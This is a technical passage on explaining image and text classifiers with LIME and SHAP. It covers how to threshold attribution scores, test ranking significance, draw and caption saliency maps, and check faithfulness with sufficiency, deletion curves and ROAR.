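
$$\phi_i^{\text{selected}} = \phi_i + \frac{1}{K+2}\sum_{j\ \text{left out}}\phi_j$$

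With K = 3, the scores left out add up to 0.13, so each selected patch gains 0.026 and the top score rises from 0.30 to about 0.33. With K = 1, the scores left out add up to 0.50 and the top score rises to 0.47, although the top patch has the same effect on the classifier in both cases.

This problem is more direct in SHAP. If a program selects three patches and then makes their scores add up to the whole change in the output, those scores must total 0.80, although the same patches total only 0.67 in the full list. The picture would then appear to explain the whole change.

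Selecting units before scoring them makes sense if there are too many to estimate well, or if the user wants the best surrogate with K units. For a picture of the relevant part, it is usually better to score all the units first and then cut, because the user still has the hidden units' scores and can report their sum.

### Using the standard error

Another kind of rule shows a unit only if its score is too far from zero to be explained by sampling noise from the random copies. With a standard error of 0.02, a score whose true value is zero would fall outside ±0.039 in 5% of runs. Eight of the ten patches have scores outside that range, although the score of 0.04 is barely outside it.

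Testing many units produces false alarms. If ten units had no effect and their errors were independent, at least one would pass the test in about 40% of runs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each patch has to pass at 0.5%. This raises the limit to ±0.056, and the patches with scores of 0.05 and 0.04 no longer pass.

These tests can show whether a unit has any measurable effect, but not whether the effect is large, and their results depend on the number of copies. With four times as many copies, the standard error falls to 0.01 and all ten patches pass the uncorrected test, including the one with −0.02. The picture then shows the whole photograph, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A sensible rule therefore also requires a minimum effect size, for example by showing only significant patches with a score of at least 0.05.

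### Checking the ranking

A user who shows the top five parts needs to know whether another run would select the same five. If the true fifth and sixth values are 0.06 and 0.05 and the errors are independent, about 36% of runs would put them in the wrong order.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests for whether a ranking is statistically significant. One test goes down the ranking and checks whether each unit really scores higher than all those below it. It stops at the first failure and returns the number of ranks verified. Another test checks only whether the top K units are the right ones, in any order, and the user has to fix K before looking at the results.

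A simple comparison of the two highest scores would be too generous, because chance helps to decide which unit comes first. Goldwasser and Hooker's test takes this into account by considering only outcomes in which the observed winner wins. If all the scores have the same standard error σ, and no third score lies above the midpoint between the two highest, x₁ and x₂, their formula reduces to

$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right]$$

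where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a certain value. Applied to the signed scores in the example, it gives the following results for each rank and its closest rival.

| Comparison | p | Verified at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.22 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 0.22 and 0.15 | 0.013 | Yes |
| 0.15 and 0.10 | 0.077 | No |

The test therefore verifies the first two ranks. If the scores stayed the same, a picture of three patches would need about a quarter more samples to pass, and a picture of the top five would need about 31 times as many, because the gap between 0.06 and 0.05 is small. It is more practical to show four patches, which would need only about twice as many samples, or to say that the fifth place is uncertain. Goldwasser and Hooker mention earlier work with a weaker guarantee, which accepts any unit whose score is within a chosen distance of the true top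 K. This seems a reasonable compromise if a difference of 0.01 doesn't matter to the user.

Adding samples until the ranking passes an ordinary test raises the error rate above the intended 5%, because each new batch gives the ranking another chance to pass by accident. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that avoid this. The first uses a sequential test, which is designed for data that arrive continuously and requires stronger evidence before it stops. The second calculates how many more samples the unclear pairs need and then draws them. At a 10% error rate, at least 90% of repeated runs should return the correct top K.

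The method assumes that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Kernel SHAP's scores are not fully independent, because it estimates them all from the same copies. Goldwasser and Hooker report that their procedures remained valid in experiments and were somewhat conservative. However, the guarantee, like agreement between repeated runs, covers only random sampling, not the choice of stand-in, units or kernel width.

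### Cut-offs that adapt to the image

MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution) sets a new cut-off for each image and also tests which units are reliably above it. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, designed it to work with any scoring method:

1. Add a little random noise to the image, and repeat this N times.
2. Compute a complete explanation for each noisy image.
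3. Pool all the scores and split them into a high group and a low group. The boundary between the groups is the cut-off h.
4. For each unit, count the explanations in which its score is above h.
5. Test whether the unit's median score is above or below h. If neither test succeeds, the unit is "undecided".

The third step uses the Jenks natural breaks algorithm, which places the boundary so that the scores within each group are as similar as possible. If a user applies it to all ten scores, the boundary falls between 0.15 and 0.10, and the picture shows three patches. If the user removes the two negative scores first, the boundary moves up and the picture shows only two patches. Natural breaks work best when the scores have a visible gap. If the scores fall smoothly, the algorithm still divides them, but the boundary means very little.

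The test in the fifth step resembles tossing a coin. If a unit's median is exactly h, its score has an equal chance of landing on either side each time. The probability that it lands above h in at least k of N explanations is

$$p = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}$$

With ten explanations, eight successes give p = 0.055 and nine give p = 0.011. At the 5% level, a unit therefore counts as important if it is above the cut-off in at least nine of the ten explanations, and as unimportant if it is above the cut-off in at most one. Units in between are undecided. Five explanations could also reach the 5% level, since five successes out of five give p = 0.031, but Gan and colleagues found that too few units then pass, so they use ten.

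The undecided group is the most useful part of the method, because an ordinary mask must either include or exclude every doubtful patch. The method needs a separate explanation for each noisy image. With LIME's usual 1,000 altered copies per explanation, ten explanations take 10,000 runs of the classifier. The test also assumes that the noise is too weak to change what the classifier does. If the noise changes the prediction, the explanations no longer describe the same prediction.

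For LIME, Gan and colleagues start from a map of zeros and ones rather than from the scores. The test then measures how regularly LIME selects a patch, but the limit on the number of patches has already largely determined the selection. If LIME may select only five patches and the fifth and sixth have nearly the same score, each will be selected only some of the time, and both will probably be undecided. This shows that the selection is unstable, but it doesn't establish that five was the right number.

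Testing each pixel separately brings back the problem of false alarms. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, more than 500 pixels would count as important by accident if every median were exactly at the cut-off, and they might form a visible patch if neighbouring errors are related. A user who tests many units should correct for their number, which requires more than ten explanations. With 50 patches and a Bonferroni correction, each one-sided test has to pass at the 0.1% level, and even ten out of ten barely passes, with p just under 0.001.

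### How much a reader can use

Statistical rules can leave more units than a person can take in, which is why there are limits such as Ribeiro and colleagues' six words and ten superpixels. Goldwasser and Hooker describe a scientist who predicts disease risk from a patient's genes and studies the highest-scoring genes further. If the laboratory can study only 20 genes, K is 20, regardless of whether the scores fall sharply after the eighth gene.

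Such a limit is acceptable as long as the caption makes clear that it is a limit. A bank that has room for four reasons in a letter to a rejected applicant can list the four columns that lowered the approval score most, but the letter shouldn't suggest that these were the only reasons. In the Labrador example, the top four positive patches leave out 30% of the total magnitude. If the scores were more even, they could easily leave out more than half.

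If the limit varies with the input, a reader might see one word for a review whose classification depends mainly on "terrible" and eight for a review with many mild complaints. A rule based on a share of the total adjusts the number automatically, and a maximum can keep the longest explanations readable. The drawback is that a reader comparing two explanations may take the longer one as stronger evidence, although the evidence might just be spread over more words.

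### When the cut-off decides which method wins

Researchers who compare explanation methods also have to choose a threshold, and their choice can determine which method scores best. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions. Each method mapped the areas that influenced the output of a neural network trained to separate melanomas from other lesions. Aksoy scaled every map from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold, and measured their overlap with the outlined lesion. The overlap is the area shared by the two regions divided by the area covered by at least one of them, so a perfect match gives 1.

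The table includes five of the seven methods, which are enough to show the pattern. XRAI adds up pixel scores over regions of the image, and Grad-CAM uses the activity of an inner layer of the network. Two others are versions of integrated gradients, and the fifth is LIME. The last column gives the area under the curve of overlap against cut-off, for cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Area under the curve |
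|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients, basic | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its result never changes. LIME's use of superpixels, which Aksoy gives as the reason, can't fully explain the constant result. If the superpixels had different scores, they would disappear one after another as the cut-off rose, and the overlap would change. The overlap would stay constant if the map contained only zeros and ones. Most likely, LIME's software had already applied a threshold, so the second threshold, which the study varied, had no effect.

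frankkramer-lab's *lime pro*, a program for explaining image classifiers, also takes the mask from LIME's `get_image_and_mask`, scales it to the range 0 to 1 and returns it as a "heatmap". A researcher could easily mistake this for a map of scores, but counting its distinct values would reveal the mistake.

The area under the curve isn't directly comparable with the overlap at a single cut-off, because the cut-offs span only 0.9. LIME's overlap is 0.1565 at every cut-off, so its area is 0.1565 × 0.9 = 0.141, which accounts for the 10% difference that Aksoy reports. For XRAI, Aksoy reports that the area is 34% lower than the overlap at a cut-off of 0.3. Dividing the area by 0.9 gives the average overlap, which is only 26% lower. The ranking by area isn't affected, since the factor of 0.9 is the same for all the methods.

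The study's figure of "over 200 percentage points" for how much the threshold can alter rankings also makes the effect sound larger than it is. It comes from basic integrated gradients, whose area is 33% below its overlap at a cut-off of 0.3 and 203% above its overlap at 0.7. The second percentage is large because the overlap at 0.7 is only 0.020. Between the two cut-offs, the overlap fell by 0.07, and the method ranked last at both. The swap in rank between LIME and XRAI is better evidence that the threshold matters.

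Averaging over many cut-offs avoids choosing one, and is better than reporting a single convenient value. But it treats every cut-off between 0.05 and 0.95 as equally relevant, including ones nobody would use for a picture. The average also depends on the scaling, because one extreme pixel can push all the others close to zero. In this study, averaging can't fix the problem with the comparison with LIME, because LIME's result depends on the number of patches the software kept.

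A mask with a fixed number of patches would also fit some lesions poorly, because lesions vary in size. If the mask covers 20% of the photograph and the lesion covers 5%, the overlap can't be more than 0.25, even if the whole lesion is inside the mask. LIME's area under the curve was 0.061 for small lesions and 0.194 for large ones. Part of this difference may be due to the fixed number of patches rather than the quality of the scores. However, Grad-CAM, which has no such limit, showed almost as large a difference, with 0.046 for small lesions and 0.171 for large ones.

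The lesion outline may also be the wrong standard, because it marks what a doctor would expect the network to use, and the network may use something else. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a baseball bat by the player and the glove. A correct explanation would highlight the player and the glove, and so would score badly against an outline of the bat. Choosing the threshold with the highest overlap would then select the picture that best matches people's expectations. Aksoy's results show that thresholds can change the ranking of the methods, but they can't show which method or threshold is most faithful to the network.

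### Choosing the cut-off by its test score

Researchers can construct tasks in which the relevant region is known. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained networks on about 45,000 brain scans to predict measurements, such as the size of one structure, that they had adjusted so that the information came from a single region. When they removed that region from the scans, the predictions failed. They then tested how well several explanation methods found the region, but did not test LIME or SHAP.

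They tried five thresholds for the brain scans, from no cut-off to the 99th percentile, which keeps the top 1% of values. They chose the 99th percentile because it gave the highest evaluation scores in nearly all cases. For ordinary photographs, they chose the 95th percentile in the same way. Cut-offs above the 99th percentile left too little for a person to interpret.

The main score was the share of the relevance left after thresholding that lies inside the correct region. It tends to favour high thresholds. Suppose the correct region in the Labrador photograph consists of the patches with scores of 0.30 and 0.22, and negative scores count by their absolute value. Without a threshold, 47% of the relevance lies inside the region. Keeping the top three patches raises this to 78%, and keeping the top two raises it to 100%. It stays at 100% with only the top patch, although half the region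 is then missing. Because the score does not penalise missing patches, a measure of how much of the region is missing should accompany it.

Researchers also need to choose the cut-off on one set of images and report the results on another, as they normally do when they tune a classifier. Every test result contains some luck, and the best of several usually contains more than the others. If five cut-offs were equally good and their results had independent errors of one percentage point, the highest result would be about 1.2 points too high on average.

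Siegel and colleagues used their validation set to tune the networks' training, but they evaluated the explanations on the test set and don't describe using separate scans to choose the percentile. This probably had little effect on their conclusions, because they report that the best threshold for each task and method gave nearly the same results as the common one and left the ranking of the methods unchanged. This check is worth copying, and it is stronger evidence than the high score at the chosen percentile. The percentiles themselves are less useful elsewhere. Each of these brain scans has millions of points, but in an image with 50 superpixels, a single superpixel is already 2% of the total, so there is no top 1% to show.

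### A procedure

For a single explanation, a user can avoid most of these problems by making the choices in a fixed order:

1. Decide whether the picture should show what supported the prediction or everything that influenced it. Keep only positive scores in the first case, and use magnitudes in the second.
2. Write down the rule and its number before looking at any pictures. If there is no obvious choice, 80% of the relevant total is a reasonable start because it adapts to the input, with a maximum that the reader can handle.
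3. If the number needs tuning, do this on other inputs and leave it unchanged for the ones in the report.
4. Compute scores for all the units, save them, and apply the rule afterwards. Check that the software hasn't already turned them into a mask.
5. Repeat the calculation with new random copies. Mark units that move in and out of the selection as undecided.
6. Show the result at a stricter and a looser cut-off as well, such as 60% and 90%. In the Labrador example, these would show three and six patches instead of four.
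7. State how many units the picture leaves out, their share of the total magnitude, and the largest hidden score on each side.

A caption for the Labrador photograph could read, "This image shows 4 of 10 patches, chosen by highest positive score up to 80% of the positive sum. The hidden patches account for 30% of the total magnitude of the scores and include one at −0.13 and one at 0.06."

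## Drawing the relevant part

The same scores and threshold can produce very different pictures. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) propose four often conflicting principles for this step. Colours should be in proportion to the scores (graphical integrity), most of the important features should be visible (coverage), shapes should be clear rather than speckled (morphological clarity), and the viewer should be able to see both the scores and the original image (layer separation).

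### Sign and colour

A map of magnitudes shows how strongly each unit affected the output, but not in which direction. In the Labrador photograph, the patches at −0.13 and 0.15 appear in almost the same orange, so a viewer could easily conclude that both helped the classifier recognise the dog. The plotting function that Seldon documents uses absolute values by default. Sundararajan and colleagues add that without signs, the maps of two very different networks can look alike.

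A map that shows only positive scores has the opposite problem, because it suggests that nothing counted against the prediction. In pixel maps, though, negative scores are sometimes redundant. Sundararajan and colleagues found that they often lie right beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on opposite sides of an edge. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and dropping the negative ones if they add nothing. This reason for dropping negative scores is weaker for LIME's patches, since a patch usually covers both sides of many edges.

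The colours have no standard meaning. In SHAP's image plots, red pixels raise the model's output and blue pixels lower it, according to the project description on PyPI. By default, the R version of LIME uses blue for patches that support the class and red for those that contradict it, according to *plot_image_explanation function*. A user who switches between the two without reading the legend would therefore reverse the meaning of the colours.

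The middle colour may also stand for a score other than zero. DIANNA's plotting function uses a scale from blue through white to red and, by default, stretches it from the map's lowest score to its highest. For the Labrador scores, which run from −0.13 to 0.30, white would stand for 0.085. Patches with scores of 0.06 and 0.05 would then appear pale blue, as if they counted against "Labrador". DIANNA's own demonstration sets equal limits on both sides of zero for the KernelSHAP map but not for the LIME map.

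### Thresholding and clipping

Clipping lowers high scores to a set limit, whereas thresholding removes low scores. For example, clipping the Labrador scores at 0.15 changes every higher score to 0.15. The strongest colour then represents 0.15 instead of 0.30, so middling scores get twice as much colour. The table shows the strength of the colour as a percentage of the maximum.

| Score | Plain map | Threshold at 0.10 | Clipped at 0.15 |
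|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.22 | 73 | 73 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.06 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

A viewer may think that the patches hidden by thresholding had no effect. Clipping makes the top three patches look equally important, although one has twice the score of another.

Clipping is useful when a few scores are far higher than the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients, with a black reference image, to explain why a network labelled a photograph "fireboat". The 500 pixels with the largest scores held only 7.7% of the total magnitude, yet a map drawn without clipping showed little more than those pixels. Across 63 images and three scoring methods, it took about 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the total.

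Clipping helps because a screen's brightness only runs from 0 to 255. To show 75% of the total positive score in the fireboat image, a map has to include pixels with only 1/25 of the highest score. If the highest score gets a brightness of 255, these pixels get about 10, which looks black. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile lowers the maximum to 5 times the score of these pixels, so their brightness rises to about 50, which is visible. But the viewer can no longer tell the top 1% of pixels apart.

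These figures don't come from SHAP or LIME. The other two methods in the comparison also score single pixels, and their scores were just as unevenly distributed, so pixel-level maps from Deep SHAP probably have the same problem. LIME's map of the Labrador photograph doesn't need clipping. Four patches account for 81% of the positive total, and the fourth has a third of the highest score, which would give it a brightness of 85 in a plain map. A user can check any map by dividing the highest score by the score at which the running total reaches 75%. If the result is below about 5, clipping won't help much.

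Some programs threshold and clip in one step. Display code on GitHub drops scores below a lower limit e, caps those above an upper limit m, and gives a score a between them the brightness

$$b = 0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{a - e}{m - e}$$

With a lower limit of 0.05, the Labrador patch that scored 0.05 gets 20% of full brightness and the patch that scored 0.04 gets none, so a viewer would see a clear boundary between two patches with nearly the same score. The code also sets all negative scores to zero, which is easy to miss because the line that does it compares brightness with 0.2.

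### Separate scales for separate pictures

The SignXAI package has a function that clips each map at its own 99th percentile and then divides the map by that value. The strongest colour therefore marks the highest scores in that image, however small they are. Suppose the patches of one photograph raise the probability of "Labrador" from 0.10 to 0.90. The patches of another raise it only from 0.10 to 0.108, and every score is a hundredth as large. After scaling, the two maps have identical colours, and a viewer would think the evidence was equally strong.

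SHAP's image plot uses the same colour scale for all pictures drawn in one function call, so readers can compare colours within a call but not between calls. In the copy of its code on Snyk, the function finds the 99.9th percentile of the absolute scores across all images and classes, and sets the limits of the scale at plus and minus that value.

This default also clips the highest scores, and because it pools the pixels of all the maps, it can clip a larger share of one map than "99.9th percentile" suggests. The example on PyPI draws ten classes for four images, or 40 maps. The top 0.1% of all their pixels is as many pixels as 4% of one map, so the function could cap every score in a single strong patch that covers 3% of its image.

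Changing scales also make it hard to follow one image over time. GitHub's *introduce max_val parameter in image plot* describes an attempt to show how the explanation of an image changed during training. The sequence made no visual sense because the scale changed with every plot. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.47.0 of March 2025 added a vmax setting that lets users fix the scale's limit. The function's reference page in SHAP's documentation doesn't list vmax, so users should check whether their installed version has it.

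A shared scale makes weak maps look pale, which some users dislike. In GitHub's *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps*, a maintainer of interpret, another explanation package, answers a request for more contrast by explaining that early releases scaled each plot separately but the package now uses one range for all of them. A pale map is correct when the scores are small, and someone who needs the detail can draw a second picture with its own labelled scale.

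### Smoothing, outlines and the rest of the image

Smoothing makes a coarse map look more detailed than it is. For example, ELI5 enlarges its heatmaps with a Lanczos filter, which blends neighbouring values. An enlarged 7-by-7 map is still based on only 49 numbers, but it has soft contours and a peak at a particular point, which the viewer may take as the exact location of the evidence.

Pixel maps have the opposite fault of looking speckled. Sundararajan and colleagues clean them with two standard image-processing operations: closing, which fills small holes, and opening, which removes small isolated spots. The cleaned map suggests that the model relied on a few solid objects. The researchers acknowledge that this may be wrong, because a model can rely on a texture that looks like noise.

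Some of the speckle seems to be irrelevant to the prediction. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the upper left corner of every training image with random pixels, so the corner contained no information about the label. Maps of the trained network's gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel, still had nonzero values there. However, the researchers point out that this doesn't make all noise irrelevant. Nobody can tell from a spot's appearance whether it matters, so it is best to keep the uncleaned map as well.

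Outlines leave the photograph visible. Sundararajan and colleagues turn the scores into a mask and divide it into connected regions. They then rank the regions by the sum of their scores, keep the top few, and draw only the borders. Everything inside a border looks equally important, and a large region with many low scores can outrank a small one with a high score. A viewer may also assume that the model recognised the outlined object as an object, but the scores aren't evidence of that.

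With a coloured overlay, the viewer has to separate the scores from the photograph underneath. DIANNA draws both layers at half opacity, so the same score can look different over a dark coat and over snow. SHAP reduces this problem by turning the photograph grey and drawing it at 15% opacity, but then small details are hard to make out. Showing the original photograph beside the map keeps those details visible, although the viewer has to match the positions by eye.

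Greying out everything below the threshold gives the clearest picture, but it is also the easiest to misread, because the hidden area looks as if it had no effect on the prediction and the viewer can't check what was in it. Dimming that area is usually better because the viewer can still see, for example, that half of the dog scored below the threshold.

### What the ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues also asked five ophthalmologists which drawings they preferred. The images were photographs of the retina that a network had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Two of the five doctors judged each image. They first graded it without help, then saw two drawings of the same integrated-gradients scores side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their assessment.

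On 87 images, the doctors preferred the plain map to a clipped one by about 2 to 1. The clipped map capped the top 5% of the scores and set the lowest 30% to zero. It highlighted irrelevant features more often, but the plain map more often missed important ones, which explains most of the cases in which a doctor preferred the clipped map. The researchers conclude that they probably clipped too much, and suggest giving users a slider.

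On 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped map, again by about 2 to 1. But the outlines missed features more often, probably because the cleaning step had removed small ones. In 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines, the doctor gave a missed feature as a reason. The study didn't test whether doctors prefer outlines to the plain map.

The study measured which drawings doctors preferred. The researchers considered diagnostic accuracy outside its scope. A doctor who has just graded a photograph may prefer the drawing that agrees with that grade. "Irrelevant" also meant irrelevant to a doctor. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the photograph that isn't a sign of the disease, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate certain cameras with certain grades. The highlighted notch would be the most useful part of the picture for a developer.

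### Reading SHAP's plots

A waterfall plot shows the scores of one prediction as a series of bars. It starts at the base value, and each bar moves the total right if the score is positive and left if it is negative, until the total reaches the model's output. The bars with the largest magnitudes are at the top. If there are too many units, the plot merges the smallest scores into one bar. With a limit of five rows, the plot for the Labrador photograph would contain:

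| Row | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.10 |
| Six other patches | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| Fourth patch | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| Third patch | +0.15 | 0.38 |
| Second patch | +0.22 | 0.60 |
| First patch | +0.30 | 0.90 |

The total is still correct because the merged bar keeps the +0.26. A mask of the same four patches omits this amount, even though the amount is larger than the second patch's score. But a merged bar can hide effects that cancel out. If it combined fifty scores of +0.02 and fifty of −0.02, its length would be zero.

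The running totals in a waterfall are not intermediate outputs of the model. For the patient with fever and cough, the waterfall goes from 0 to 1 to 2, but the model only outputs 0, 5 or 2.

A force plot puts the same scores on a single line. Red segments on the left show scores that raise the output, blue segments on the right show scores that lower it, and they meet at the model's output. For the Labrador photograph, the red segments have a total length of 0.95 and end at 0.90, so they begin at −0.05. The blue segments extend from 0.90 to 1.05. Neither −0.05 nor 1.05 is a possible probability, and the plot doesn't mean that the classifier ever gave either value. The plot leaves segments shorter than a cut-off unlabelled, and SHAP's release notes record a correction to this cut-off for negative scores in version 0.45.0.

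A beeswarm plot covers many predictions at once. Each row is a feature, each dot is one prediction, and the dot's horizontal position is the feature's score. The colour shows whether the feature's value was high (red) or low (blue), so a red dot can have a negative score. The plot shows ten features by default, according to the guide to SHAP 0.48 on Tessl.

Suppose a beeswarm plot covers all four patients in the sickness table, and removing a symptom means treating the patient as not having it. In the row for fever, the two patients without fever have blue dots at 0. The patient with fever alone has a red dot at 5, and the patient with both symptoms has a red dot at 1. The gap between the red dots shows that the effect of fever depends on something else, but the plot doesn't identify cough as the cause.

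A text plot colours the background of each word or token red or blue according to its score. For a single text, the code on Hugging Face scales the colours by the largest absolute score. In the film review with +0.4 for "brilliant" and −0.2 for "slow", "brilliant" gets the strongest red and "slow" a blue of half that strength. Scores of +0.04 and −0.02 would produce the same colours.

An image plot shows the photograph next to one map for each class. If the scores are for separate colour values, the plotting function adds each pixel's three scores before choosing a colour. A pixel with +0.02 for red and −0.02 for blue is therefore transparent, like a pixel that doesn't affect the model's output. According to SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition*, more runs of the model give finer patches in a map, so coarse patches don't necessarily mean that the model relied on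 large areas.

### What the caption must state

A reader needs the following information to interpret the picture:

- **Class explained.** SHAP's ResNet50 example draws the four most probable classes for each image, so the same column can stand for different classes in different rows.
- **Output.** The caption should give its value and say whether it is a probability or log-odds.
- **Base value.** Without it, the reader can't tell how large a change the scores explain.
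- **Stand-in.** It is best to copy the exact setting. In SHAP's *image plot* example, the setting fills gaps from their surroundings, but the comment above it describes a blurred background.
- **Threshold.** The caption should state the rule, its value, and the total score of the units it hides.
- **Sign.** The reader needs to know what each colour means and whether the picture leaves out negative scores.
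- **Scale.** This includes the score at full colour, any clipping or smoothing, and whether other pictures use the same scale.

For the Labrador photograph, a caption could read, "The colours show SHAP scores for the probability of 'Labrador', which is 0.90 for this photograph and 0.10 when grey replaces all ten patches. Red patches raise the probability and blue patches lower it. Full colour means a score of ±0.30 in every picture in this series. The scores are not clipped or smoothed. The three dimmed patches have scores smaller than 0.05 in magnitude, which add up to +0.05."

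## Testing whether the displayed part carries the prediction

The highlighted part may have little to do with the prediction, even if the caption fully describes how someone made the picture. The simplest check is to run the trained model twice more, once with only the highlighted part and once with only the rest.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark made up of seven text datasets, turn these two runs into scores. If m(x) is the model's probability for the predicted class on the full text x, and r is the displayed part, then

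$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

where x∖r is the text without the displayed part. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because the probability falls when the displayed words disappear. It has a low sufficiency score, because the displayed words alone give nearly the same probability as the full text. The name is confusing, since words with a low sufficiency score are the ones that suffice.

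Suppose a classifier behaves exactly like the surrogate in the film-review example. The full review gets 0.7, "brilliant" alone gets 0.9 and "slow" alone gets 0.3. If the picture shows only "brilliant", comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The negative value is harmless here because the hidden word, "slow", counted against the prediction.

For the sickness score, suppose the picture shows only fever. The model outputs 2 for the patient with both symptoms, 5 for fever alone and 5 for cough alone, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 2 − 5 = −3. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative comprehensiveness score counterintuitive if the displayed part was the reason for the prediction. Here the negative value correctly describes the model, since curing the fever would raise the sickness score. But fever's Shapley value is 1 out of 2, and a viewer who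 reads this as "half of the output" would expect the model to output 1 for fever alone.

A unit's share of the total therefore doesn't predict the model's output on the displayed part. This is also true of much simpler models, such as the two-unit models in the table. Each model outputs 1 when both units are present and 0 when both are missing, and both units have a Shapley value of 0.5.

| Model | Sufficiency with one unit shown | Comprehensiveness with one unit shown |
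|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 for each unit present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outputs 1 if at least one unit is present | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs 1 only if both units are present | 1 | 1 |

A picture of one unit captioned "50% of the total" would be correct for all three models. In the model that needs at least one unit, either the displayed unit or the hidden one is enough to produce the output. In the model that needs both, the displayed unit is necessary but has no effect on its own. Someone who runs only one of the tests could easily mistake one kind of model for another.

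The results also need a baseline. Suppose the four highest-scoring patches of the Labrador photograph give a probability of 0.70 on their own, against 0.90 for the whole photograph. The sufficiency score is the difference, 0.20, but almost any four patches might do as well. Ten patches form only 210 groups of four, so a user can test them all and report how many do better than the displayed group. With more patches, testing a few hundred random groups of the same size gives a rough answer. DeYoung and colleagues include random rankings for the same reason.

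### Deletion and insertion curves

Both tests use only the units selected by one threshold, so a different threshold can change the result. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat both tests with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the differences.

For images, researchers usually draw a curve. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the deletion and insertion curves that Telnoff and colleagues later used for scanned documents. These curves track the output while a program removes or restores pixels in order of importance. If the steps are small and equally spaced, the areas under the curves are

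$$\text{deletion} = f(x) - \text{average comprehensiveness}, \qquad \text{insertion} = f(x) - \text{average sufficiency}$$

Petsiuk and colleagues replace missing pixels differently for the two curves. For insertion they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because an area restored on a plain canvas can look like an object. An oval, for example, might look like a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. They compared LIME with their own method, RISE, on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

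| Network | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| VGG16 | LIME | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did better than LIME throughout, and the researchers attribute this to LIME's superpixels. However, LIME used 1,000 altered copies per image, while RISE used 8,000 for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG16. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the superpixels from the effect of sample size.

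*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours maps that highlight a few small regions, because removing them makes the output fall quickly, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which add useful secondary details to the blank image. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and so tests the model on more familiar inputs. The argument is sensible, but deletion is also the test on which the paper's own method does best.

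For a particular picture, the area under a curve is less informative than the point that matches the picture's threshold. If the picture shows 20% of the image, the important values are the outputs with that 20% alone and with the other 80% alone. The area gives equal weight to every other percentage, including those where almost nothing remains. It can also obscure unexpected changes in the output. For the patient with fever and cough, the deletion curve rises from 2 to 5 before ending at 0, but its average doesn't show the rise.

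### Retraining the model on incomplete inputs

All these tests run the model on incomplete inputs, as LIME and SHAP do when they compute scores. The model may behave differently on such unfamiliar inputs, so the tests can't settle whether the scores are distorted. If grey patches distort a classifier's output, they distort both LIME's scores and a test that uses grey patches, and the two may agree for that reason.

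In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information a network needs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

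Their solution is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute an importance map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the most important, with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for several shares, from 10% to 90%.

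The better a map ranks the inputs, the faster accuracy should fall as the top-ranked inputs are removed. The researchers first tried this on artificial data with 16 columns, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless columns as the most important. Accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain the model, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless columns were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. On photographs, three common methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. The study didn't test LIME or SHAP.

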